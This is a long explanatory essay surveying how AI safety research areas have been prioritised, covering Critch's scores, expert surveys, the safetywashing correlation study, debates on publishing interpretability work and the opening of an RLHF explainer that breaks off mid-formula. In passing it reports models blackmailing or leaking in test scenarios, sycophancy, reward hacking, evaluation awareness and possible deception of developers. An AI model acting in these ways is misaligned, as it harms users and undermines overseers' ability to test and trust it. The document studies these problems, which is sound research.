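*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores research fields out of 10 for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and deliberately ignored what other researchers thought. Helpfulness is the effect of further work on human survival, taking into account everyone who would use the results, not only careful people. Educational value is how much someone worried about extinction would learn by studying the field. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, so a popular field can still be neglected.

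| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | making an AI system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | algorithms for group decisions, such as voting | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
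| Human-robot interaction | how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | keeping automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | avoiding unintended harm while doing a task | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | the mathematical theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
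| Robustness | reliable behaviour in conditions unlike the training data | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | learning what people want | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two lowest-scoring fields got their scores because companies would do the work anyway. Technology companies need robust systems before they can release products, and advertisers have always paid to find out what people want. Extra research in either field therefore mostly helps companies release AI sooner. Critch applied the same reasoning to alignment research in general, which he thought would hasten the release of powerful systems and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. In 2011 he had foreseen that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work. He now had a similar feeling that alignment would take off and that work on how AI systems fit into society would be needed as a result.

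Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored 2 because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Research on cooperation between separately trained systems might prevent destructive conflicts, but it could also help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people.

Interpretability scored 8 partly because it helps developers avoid misjudging their own systems. Critch thought its most important use might be diplomatic, since rival countries could agree on rules for AI more easily if they could see what each other's systems were doing. Accountability scored 8 because outsiders could not see what technology companies were doing. In 2020 an AI company could build something more dangerous than synthetic viruses in private under almost no rules, while a drug company needs certification before it can make such viruses and must then follow set safety procedures and submit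 to outside audits.

The case for computational social choice depends on a longer forecast. Critch expected that once developers could align powerful AI with individual users, they would face economic and political pressure to sell it widely. Events would then move too fast for people to follow, and only other algorithms could keep these systems answerable to human interests. Someone would have to decide how those algorithms should combine the wishes of many people, which is the problem this field studies. Critch opposed leaving that decision to future AI systems because people would be less able to check the answers.

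A single score doesn't show the reasons behind it, so agent foundations and robustness both look like weak fields if you read only the table. Agent foundations scored 3 because its results could be very helpful or very harmful, while robustness scored 1 because Critch thought it made little difference.

### Research that makes a rule feasible

Critch believed technical research could reduce existential risk mainly by preparing for governance demands, his term for social and political pressure on AI companies to achieve or avoid some effect on society. A company can resist a proposed rule by saying that nobody knows how to comply. That objection is easier to maintain when the necessary method is ten years of research away than when it is one. Researchers who anticipate a demand and publish honest progress towards meeting it make the rule easier to pass.

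Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that a lack of research was the obstacle. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if its records are inadequate. They could treat AI companies the same way without any new technology. Daniel Filan objected that Critch seemed to treat demands for regulation as good by default, although established companies often capture their regulators. Critch answered that he valued the European Union's data protection law mainly because it had started a process of public control that people could improve later.

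Recent experience supports both Holtman and Critch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. But it also reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research could not treat its test results for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 as reliable evidence of alignment, because the model so often stated that it was being tested. A law requiring developers to prove that a model is aligned would face the problem Critch described.

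### A million safe operations

To show why the theory of agents matters, Critch imagined at least a million occasions on which a person hands a task to an AI system, a company releases a system into a new setting, or one AI system upgrades another. If each is safe with probability *p*, all of them are safe with probability *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For that probability to reach even 55 per cent, *p* must be about 99.99994 per cent, or roughly six failures in ten million. If *p* were 99.999 per cent, the chance that all million were safe would be about 1 in 22,000.

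This simple version treats the risks as separate. Copies of the same AI system share their faults, so evidence that one copy is safe is also some evidence that the others are, but a single overlooked fault could affect them all.

Critch also asked how anyone could know that an operation tested a thousand times in a controlled setting would be safe a million times, when the setting keeps changing. He recognised this as a robustness question and gave it as his main reason for finding that field educational. Paul Christiano replied that answering it is basically the goal of robustness research, which makes a helpfulness score of 1 hard to understand.

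### Whether alignment to one user comes first

Christiano also disputed Critch's claim that robustness research would only bring release dates forward. To illustrate the claim with invented numbers, suppose a company will release a system once its reliability reaches 7 points. Reliability is now 5 and rises by one point a year, so the release is two years away. If researchers add two points, the company releases the system at once, and it is no more reliable than it would have been if released two years later.

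Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose the company instead waits until reliability and speed add up to 12. Reliability is fixed at 5, while speed starts at 4 and rises by one point a year. The company will release the system in three years with a reliability of 5. If researchers add two points of reliability, it will release a safer system, with a reliability of 7, but two years sooner. Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor.

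There is now evidence for both models. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to their adoption, which fits Critch's view. Yet companies released far more agents in 2025 despite those doubts, so they do not seem to be waiting for a fixed standard.

The larger dispute was over alignment itself. Critch had described two ways alignment research might prevent extinction. It could serve as a metaphor for aligning the whole effect of AI with human survival, or people could use aligned AI to govern other powerful technology. He thought the second came close to taking over the world in the name of safety. Christiano answered that alignment research could help more directly, because AI systems far more competent than people might do things nobody wants, and this is less likely if developers can control what their systems are trying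 to do. Firms and governments could then use aligned AI through existing institutions, for instance to negotiate and draft agreements.

Critch replied that making everyone more powerful does not make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems that are transparent and visibly fair, because otherwise people will fight over what the systems are doing and whom they benefit. Failures of this kind made up the largest share of his estimate of existential risk.

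Some readers thought the single-user problem had to come first because the other problems build on it. One, writing as Nisan, said that an AI system that helps two people draw up a contract within rules set by a third would first have to reliably do what a person wants. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, observed that most governance demands are vague, such as the demand that AI should not deceive people into thinking it is human. To comply, developers must turn the demand into a training signal, which is close to preference learning, and then make the behaviour hold in new situations, which is robustness. So the two fields Critch rated lowest look useful by his own standard of preparing for future rules.

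Shah agreed that companies have strong reasons to align their systems. He put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at about 10 per cent without special effort from people concerned about the long-term future, and was more optimistic than Critch about governance. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, wrote that the right priority depends on how hard each problem is, how fast it would be solved anyway, and whether one has to be solved before the other. She was not convinced that Critch had shown the social problem should come first. Critch responded with another essay describing how interactions among many AI systems could cause extinction.

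Critch's low scores assume that companies will pay for the kind of alignment that prevents catastrophe. Nisan doubted that a product would be aligned enough just because it passed internal review and avoided immediate lawsuits. Nielsen observed about markets in general that customers punish failures they can see. If a system behaves well until it is too powerful to correct, customers will notice the failure too late, so commercial work on preferences could leave that problem unsolved.

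### Cooperation that also helps threats

Sammy Martin, a graduate student, noticed that scoring whole fields is difficult because one project can belong to fields with different scores. A project that uses voting rules to make separately trained AI systems cooperate counts as both multi-agent reinforcement learning, which scored 2, and computational social choice, which scored 7. A funder has to judge such a project by the particular ability it would produce.

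Many abilities that help AI systems cooperate also help them do harm. Suppose two companies' AI systems could earn a total of 10 units in a joint venture, but each expects the other to break its promise, so neither takes part. If both can make binding commitments, they go ahead and get 5 units each. One of them could then use the same ability to commit to destroying the other's 5 units unless it hands over 2. If the threat is believable, the other system gives in and the split becomes 7 to 3. Two systems that trust each other can also fix prices at their customers' expense.

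The research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* acknowledges that cooperative skill can be used to exclude others and is sometimes hard to separate from coercion. In March 2022, Jesse Clifton, a research analyst at the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Martin gave a talk on "differential progress in cooperative AI" and how to measure it, in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* seminar series. The idea applies differential technological development to individual abilities. Researchers would favour abilities that help AI systems reach good agreements more than they help those systems threaten or collude.

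An introductory essay, *Cooperative AI*, adds a replaceability argument. It concedes that the abilities needed for cooperation also serve deception, manipulation and extortion, but argues that other AI research is already producing them, so the field should study these abilities as they appear and encourage their good uses. It is not yet clear that anyone can do this. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund theory and experiments on how far the good abilities can be developed ahead of the bad. Until there are results, a project's promise to improve cooperation is not enough to show that it is safe.

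### What other specialists favour

Critch's scores were one person's opinion. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded.

Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages. The table shows a selection from the top 15.

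| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of AI systems | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
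| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 |
| 13 | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |

Testing and monitoring did best, and the mathematical theory of machine learning did worst. Respondents rated some security work, such as controlling access to AI systems, as highly important but too hard for $10 million. The results support Critch's interest in conflicts between many people and systems. They are also consistent with his score of 2 for multi-agent reinforcement learning, because he was scoring work on training groups of AI systems, while the survey's areas concern testing and securing them.

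The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had given it 4 instead of 5. O'Brien and colleagues also excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings, and could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields. The survey has a more basic limit for choosing what to avoid, because they did not ask in either question whether the research might do harm. One respondent still warned that work on forecasting new abilities could also help developers create dangerous ones.

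*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is based on agreement instead of scores. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in April 2025. The organisers combined existing research agendas and revised the draft after several rounds of comments to find "points of broad consensus". The report grouped research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a fourth group, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because prevention had proved insufficient.

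They also identify "areas of mutual interest", where rivals can share results without losing much competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Examples include risk thresholds and ways of verifying that others keep their commitments. Critch's reasoning suggests that public money would do the most good here, since a company has less reason to pay for work that gives it no advantage. However, a document that needs broad agreement is more useful for identifying work that few people oppose than for settling a dispute like the one between Critch and Christiano.

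In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), Benjamin Todd tries to choose measures without settling such disputes, by looking for ones that help, or at least do little harm, according to many different views. He prefers the most neglected of these. His 11 priorities include outside testing of AI models, plans for an emergency off switch, better security at AI companies, and defences against engineered pandemics. He also wants to keep any one company or country from gaining unchecked power, which is close to Critch's concern.

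But Todd's first priority is faster progress on alignment and on methods for controlling misaligned systems. Critch argued in 2020 that alignment research hastens dangerous deployment, and if he is right, it fails Todd's test. Todd looked for proposals that the people he most respects agree on, so a different group might have produced a different list. He accepts that any of his proposals could backfire, and his eleventh priority is to improve the list.

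### Critch's forecasts so far

Critch's forecasts are for 2030, which is still more than three years away, but some already look better than others. He was right that preference learning would get enough money and attention, since it became a standard part of training language models. His forecast that accountability would remain half neglected also looks reasonable. Companies now routinely test their models, and some laws require them to assess risks, but Bengio and colleagues still call AI auditing immature.

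He expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2, because companies would need to understand their own products. That now looks optimistic. In the 2025 survey, understanding how language models reason got the highest possible score for importance but only 3.5 for tractability, and Todd still includes interpretability among the areas that need far more effort.

Critch forecast a fall from 4 to 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Companies have become more interested in using many AI agents, but Bengio and colleagues say that methods for managing the risks of multi-agent systems are less mature than other safeguards for agents. Critch had doubted that researchers in the field would pay more attention to society unless arguments like his changed their thinking.

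Robustness fits Critch's method least well. Critch defined neglect by how much progress is still needed, and he forecast a score of 1 for robustness because companies had strong reasons to pay for progress. But Bengio and colleagues report that agents still do consistently worse on real tasks than their test results suggest. Commercial demand has predicted where companies would spend money better than it has predicted which problems they would solve.

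## Safety research that also raises general capability

Critch gave low scores to research that companies would fund anyway, because he expected it mostly to bring release dates forward. Two years later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied a similar concern to individual projects. It proposed that a safety project should improve the balance between safety and general capability, meaning a model's ability across many unrelated tasks. Under this rule, making a model safer only by making it more capable does not count, because capability would improve without safety researchers' help.

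Suppose a model scores 50 on a safety test and 50 on a general capability test, so its ratio of safety to capability is 1. One team raises only the safety score, to 60, which brings the ratio to 1.2. A second team raises both scores to 60, and the ratio stays at 1. A third raises safety to 66 and capability to 60, for a ratio of 1.1. The second team doesn't meet the standard of raising the ratio. The third does, but Hendrycks and Mazeika advise cautious researchers to work like the first team and avoid raising general capability at all.

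They meant the ratio as a rough measure. A ten-point gain on one test is not equivalent to a ten-point gain on another, and neither score shows how soon the danger or the safeguard will arrive. The third team's work might still bring the danger forward by more than it brings the safeguard forward.

### Reasons for the rule

Their main reason is that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and may plan further ahead and avoid irreversible actions. It could also do more damage if it has bad goals or someone misuses it. Being knowledgeable and quick-witted does not make an agent honest or kind. A safety gain that comes with extra capability therefore has an uncertain effect on total risk.

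Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important problems can be studied without them, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build such models. Others say that a team with good motives should race ahead and build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that nobody can count on keeping a large lead over the whole field, and that the money might do more good if spent on safety. A third objection is that safety work creates false confidence and so leads companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave this objection less weight in 2022 because many companies had no credible safety effort that could create such confidence. That answer has held up less well than the other two, since large AI companies now have safety teams and publish their test results.

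To apply the rule, researchers fill in a questionnaire about their own paper. Six of its questions concern the balance:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capability?
- How might it hasten general capability or existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that capability researchers already work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness?
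- In people, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the ability in question?
- Does safety improve along with other capabilities, or because of them?

The first two questions need written answers, and the others need only a tick. No single answer settles the matter. Researchers should also measure how much their method changes the safety score and how much it changes a general capability score, such as accuracy at recognising ordinary images. This goes further than Critch and Krueger's template, in which researchers list possible harms but not their size.

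### Anomaly detection and adversarial training

Anomaly detection means noticing unexpected inputs or behaviour so that a person can step in or the system can act cautiously. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could report progress on anomaly detection after merely building a better classifier. But Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy, so research in this field can improve safety without raising general capability much.

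Outlier exposure is a safety method that trains a detector on varied examples of unusual data. The most likely spillover into general capability that its inventors could think of was that it might help models choose which examples to learn from, a technique that was not very powerful at the time. Their assessment is plausible, but a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own work depends heavily on their candour.

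Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool it. It easily passes the test of not raising general capability, because it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. It was also flagged under a separate question about competitive pressure because of these drawbacks, and most companies that used image classifiers did not adopt it. The effect on capability can depend on the kind of model, since other researchers had found that adversarial training improved the overall performance of some language models.

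Whether safety research also raises general capability depends largely on how researchers define their goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and recommend working on calibration and honesty because accuracy is an ordinary capability. They also object to teaching models which summaries or answers users prefer, because users prefer smarter models. Training on human feedback is the best-known disputed example of this kind of work. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather teach models about lasting values such as friendship and knowledge.

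In a later part of the forum series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and his co-author favour the narrow goal of honesty, meaning that a model asserts only what it believes to be true. They concede that even this goal might lead to more capable models, because a good lie detector could uncover knowledge a model had not been using.

### Turning the rule into a measurement

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checks whether safety tests measure anything other than general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

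The researchers collected the scores of 27 base models, which only continue text, and 26 chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions. The scores came from 12 general tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The researchers then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most across the models. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models and 78 per cent among the base models.

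Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Here is the same calculation for five invented models with two general tests and three safety tests.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting misuse | Lacking weapons knowledge |
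|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −3.0 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 55 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 65 | 0.0 | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 3.0 | 75 | 70 | 40 |

The first step puts the general tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The maths scores have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so model A's score of 20 becomes −1.5. Its reading score also becomes −1.5. With only two tests that broadly agree, principal component analysis weights them equally, so adding the two numbers is enough to rank the models.

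The correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For five models, this is 1 − *S*/20. The truthfulness order is the capability order with B and C swapped, so *S* is 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 0.9. *S* is 20 for resisting misuse, which gives a correlation of 0, and 38 for lacking weapons knowledge, which gives −0.9.

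### Which safety tests rose with capability

Ren and colleagues judged whether a correlation was high by comparing it with the correlation of about 0.82 between two American university entrance exams in mathematics, the SAT and the ACT, and with the average correlation of about 0.68 among the general tests in their study. They called anything below 0.40 low. The table gives a selection of their results for chat models.

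| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
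| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Calibration error | having confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| GCG | resisting computer-generated attack text | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

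Scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed general capability, so developers could raise them by training a bigger model. But models also became more sycophantic and gained more dangerous knowledge as they improved.

Results often differed within one field. Models that knew more about ethics did not behave better in the adventure games. Scores on older robustness tests, which use misleading or altered text, mostly rose with capability, while scores on tests of deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards did not. In BBQ, a test of social bias, scores on questions with too little information to answer had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, compared with 0.77 for questions with a clear answer. Google DeepMind had reported scores on the questions with a clear answer as a safety result, although BBQ's creators included those questions only for comparison.

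How closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy depends on its formula. Suppose one model is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence, while another is right 95 per cent of the time and always reports 95 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.21 for the first model and 0.0475 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though it isn't. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

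Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule concerns how a particular method changes a given model, while the study's correlations compare different models. A researcher might find a way to improve one model's TruthfulQA score without making it more capable, even though capable models usually do better on that test. Ren and colleagues replied that researchers do not stick to such careful comparisons. In image recognition research, early measures of robustness corrected for general accuracy, but later work shifted towards measures that did not. This is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises a high TruthfulQA score, but a weaker reason to dismiss a researcher who reports a method's effect on both TruthfulQA and general capability.

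### Results from newer models

Later studies used different tests, so they are not exact replications, but they also found that more capable models are not reliably safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to behave harmfully in areas such as cybersecurity. Safety on this test correlated only weakly (about 0.10) with users' ratings of the models' general quality.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models released in 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with one test of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science. Across 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. This correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the set to 40 models. The correlation between capability and resistance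 to misuse rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Both changes could be due to chance. Among models with similar capability scores, safety also differed by developer, so developers' choices may matter more than capability does.

They also found that small samples can mislead. With seven models, two safety tests seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in strength, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had more than 18 models, but many came from the same few families, and all are now old. Ren and colleagues advised checking the correlations again as training methods change.

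### When the correlation misleads

A high correlation between safety scores and general capability may mean that improving capability solves the safety problem. If better models make fewer factual mistakes, the world is safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should then work on something else. That makes sense if the improvement continues and arrives in time, but it is risky if the test covers only the easy part of the problem. For example, a model could avoid every misconception in TruthfulQA and still deceive its developers when it has something to gain.

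GPQA is a set of science questions so difficult that non-experts cannot easily check the answers. It was written to help researchers study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A model's score measures how much science it knows, but testing supervision requires checking whether a person using the model reaches the right answer. The 0.78 correlation between GPQA scores and general capability is therefore weak evidence about research on supervision, although Ren and colleagues are right that some of this research has turned into ordinary work on answering questions better.

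A low correlation proves even less, since a test that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a test is good. Wang and colleagues found a more realistic problem with R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

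Some tests also reward incompetence. AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, gives the same credit to an agent that tries and fails as to one that refuses. On WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge, a model that knows nothing would be rated as safe as possible. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates incompetence from safe choices in eight AI agents that operate phones. General capability had a correlation of 0.91 with avoiding failures caused by inability, but only 0.24 with choosing safely once those failures were excluded.

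### Whether anyone will use the method

Developers may not use a safety method that has no other benefit. Suppose one method halves the risk from a system but makes it slower, and developers adopt it for only 10 per cent of systems. If all systems are equally risky, the total risk falls by 5 per cent. Another method cuts the risk by 20 per cent and also makes the system more useful, so developers adopt it for 90 per cent of systems, and the total risk falls by 18 per cent. The stricter form of the rule favours the first method, but the second is better unless its added usefulness makes the danger arrive so much sooner that it cancels the gain.

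Hendrycks and Mazeika were aware of the problem. They recommend making safety features cheaper, and adversarial training failed their test of whether a method reduces capability or profit too much. Together with the spillover test, this favours methods that neither help nor hinder general capability, and there may be few of them. They also recommend research on AI that avoids gaining unnecessary power, although they expect it to make systems less useful, and they ask which military would want such a system without an international agreement. Passing the spillover test is of little use for such methods unless a law or agreement makes people adopt them.

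### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability is a difficult case for the rule, and Ren and colleagues' correlations don't cover it because it lacked established tests. Critch had scored it 8 out of 10 for helpfulness. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what calculations a neural network performs internally. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan asked whether its findings might speed up AI more than they improve alignment. A finding might directly suggest a better design or inspire someone else to look for one. Good tools could also help developers find and fix faults faster.

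Hobbhahn and Chan thought that existing interpretability work had contributed to very few advances in capability, but suspected this was because interpretability was not yet good enough to be useful. If so, its harmless record is weak evidence that future work will be harmless, as TsviBT argued about neuroscience. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how to share findings, showing risky ones to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

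The researchers they consulted disagreed. One, who signed as Lucius, thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably build a much better one. A commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for nuclear reactors and bombs. Nate Soares wanted a large community that shared its findings internally and promised not to use them to advance capability until people understood intelligence much better.

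Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought secrecy would do more harm by stunting a young field. He thought choosing the right projects was more important, since a project too dangerous to publish is usually not worth starting. Stephen Casper agreed on that point and added that making models more interpretable often makes them less capable.

Another argument for openness is that interpretability tools improve through use, as thousands of people report faults and make small changes. The writer 1a3orn would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years' time if everyone could easily look inside their models by then. This trade depends on the safeguard arriving before the danger, and nobody in the debate had measured how much sooner open tools would bring either.

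### The case of the hungry hippos

The one concrete example in the debate was H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", a language model design that a group of researchers published in December 2022. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares every word in a text with the others. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs 100 times as much. In H3, computation grows in proportion to *n* log *n* for a text of length *n*, so going from 1,000 words to 10,000 would take only about 13 times as much.

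*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, traces part of the inspiration for the H3 design to Anthropic's research on induction heads, small circuits that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. The H3 paper credits that research for its sketch of how attention can solve a simple memory task. The paper on Hyena, a later design based on H3, states that it "would not have been possible" without several sources of inspiration, including research of this kind.

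The acknowledgements show that the findings influenced these researchers, but not that the designs would have come much later without the findings or that the designs improved the best models. The post said the two papers were unlikely to speed up AI much. In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Hobbhahn's co-author wrote that he knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had reached the most capable models. Another commenter replied that interpretability had produced just as few advances in alignment, and recommended studying models' values instead of how models work in general. Others answered that general understanding may help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

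*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied the influence of interpretability research on the wider field of language processing, using citations among 185,384 papers and a survey of 138 people in the field. Of 456 papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on its ten most cited works, more than a third proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Respondents mostly thought that progress without interpretability research would have been slower but not impossible. Half of them gave improving models' capabilities as one reason the research matters.

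These results suggest that spillover occurs but has not driven the biggest advances. Mosbach and colleagues included almost any work that explains how language models behave, and such a broad definition can make the spillover look larger. They also left out the blogs where much of the mechanistic research appears. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website, credits studies of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models, but notes that many of these studies were informal and unlike typical interpretability research.

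Much of the research is still public. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the field's unsolved problems in an openly available journal. Employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete to build the most capable models, helped write it, as did Nanda and Casper from the 2023 debate. Outsiders cannot tell from such papers what the companies keep secret. If a company learned how to make its models much better by looking inside them, it would have a commercial reason to keep the method secret, but not to stop using it.

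## Training models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. Critch had given this kind of research one of his two lowest scores, because he expected companies to pay for it anyway. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether people worried about AI should have worked on it.

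### Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system makes many attempts, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for a game that keeps score. But nobody knows how to write a good scoring formula for scrambling an egg, and a robot trained with a rough formula may score highly without doing what anyone wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connects this problem to wider concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. Its solution is to let people judge the behaviour, since they can often recognise a good result that they could not produce or define.

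Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer and do the scoring. People only had to watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one, which they found easier to do consistently than scoring each clip.

If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

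P = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the first clip has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 2, the model gives a probability of about 73 per cent that the person picks the first. Chess ratings work in the same way, and a difference of one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if the person picks the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce these penalties.

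The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, using 700 human comparisons per task. It did less well on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons each, although it equalled or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of them. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's experience. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

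In the same experiments, when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally forever. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported more cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended.

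### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's best-known early use of the method on language models. The researchers started with GPT-3, which continued text fluently but often ignored instructions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. For each of many other prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers. The researchers trained a reward model on the pairs of answers in each ranking, 36 pairs for a ranking of nine. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

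A model that pursues only predicted reward may drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The training maximised the average of

*r* − *β* ln(*p*/*p*₀)

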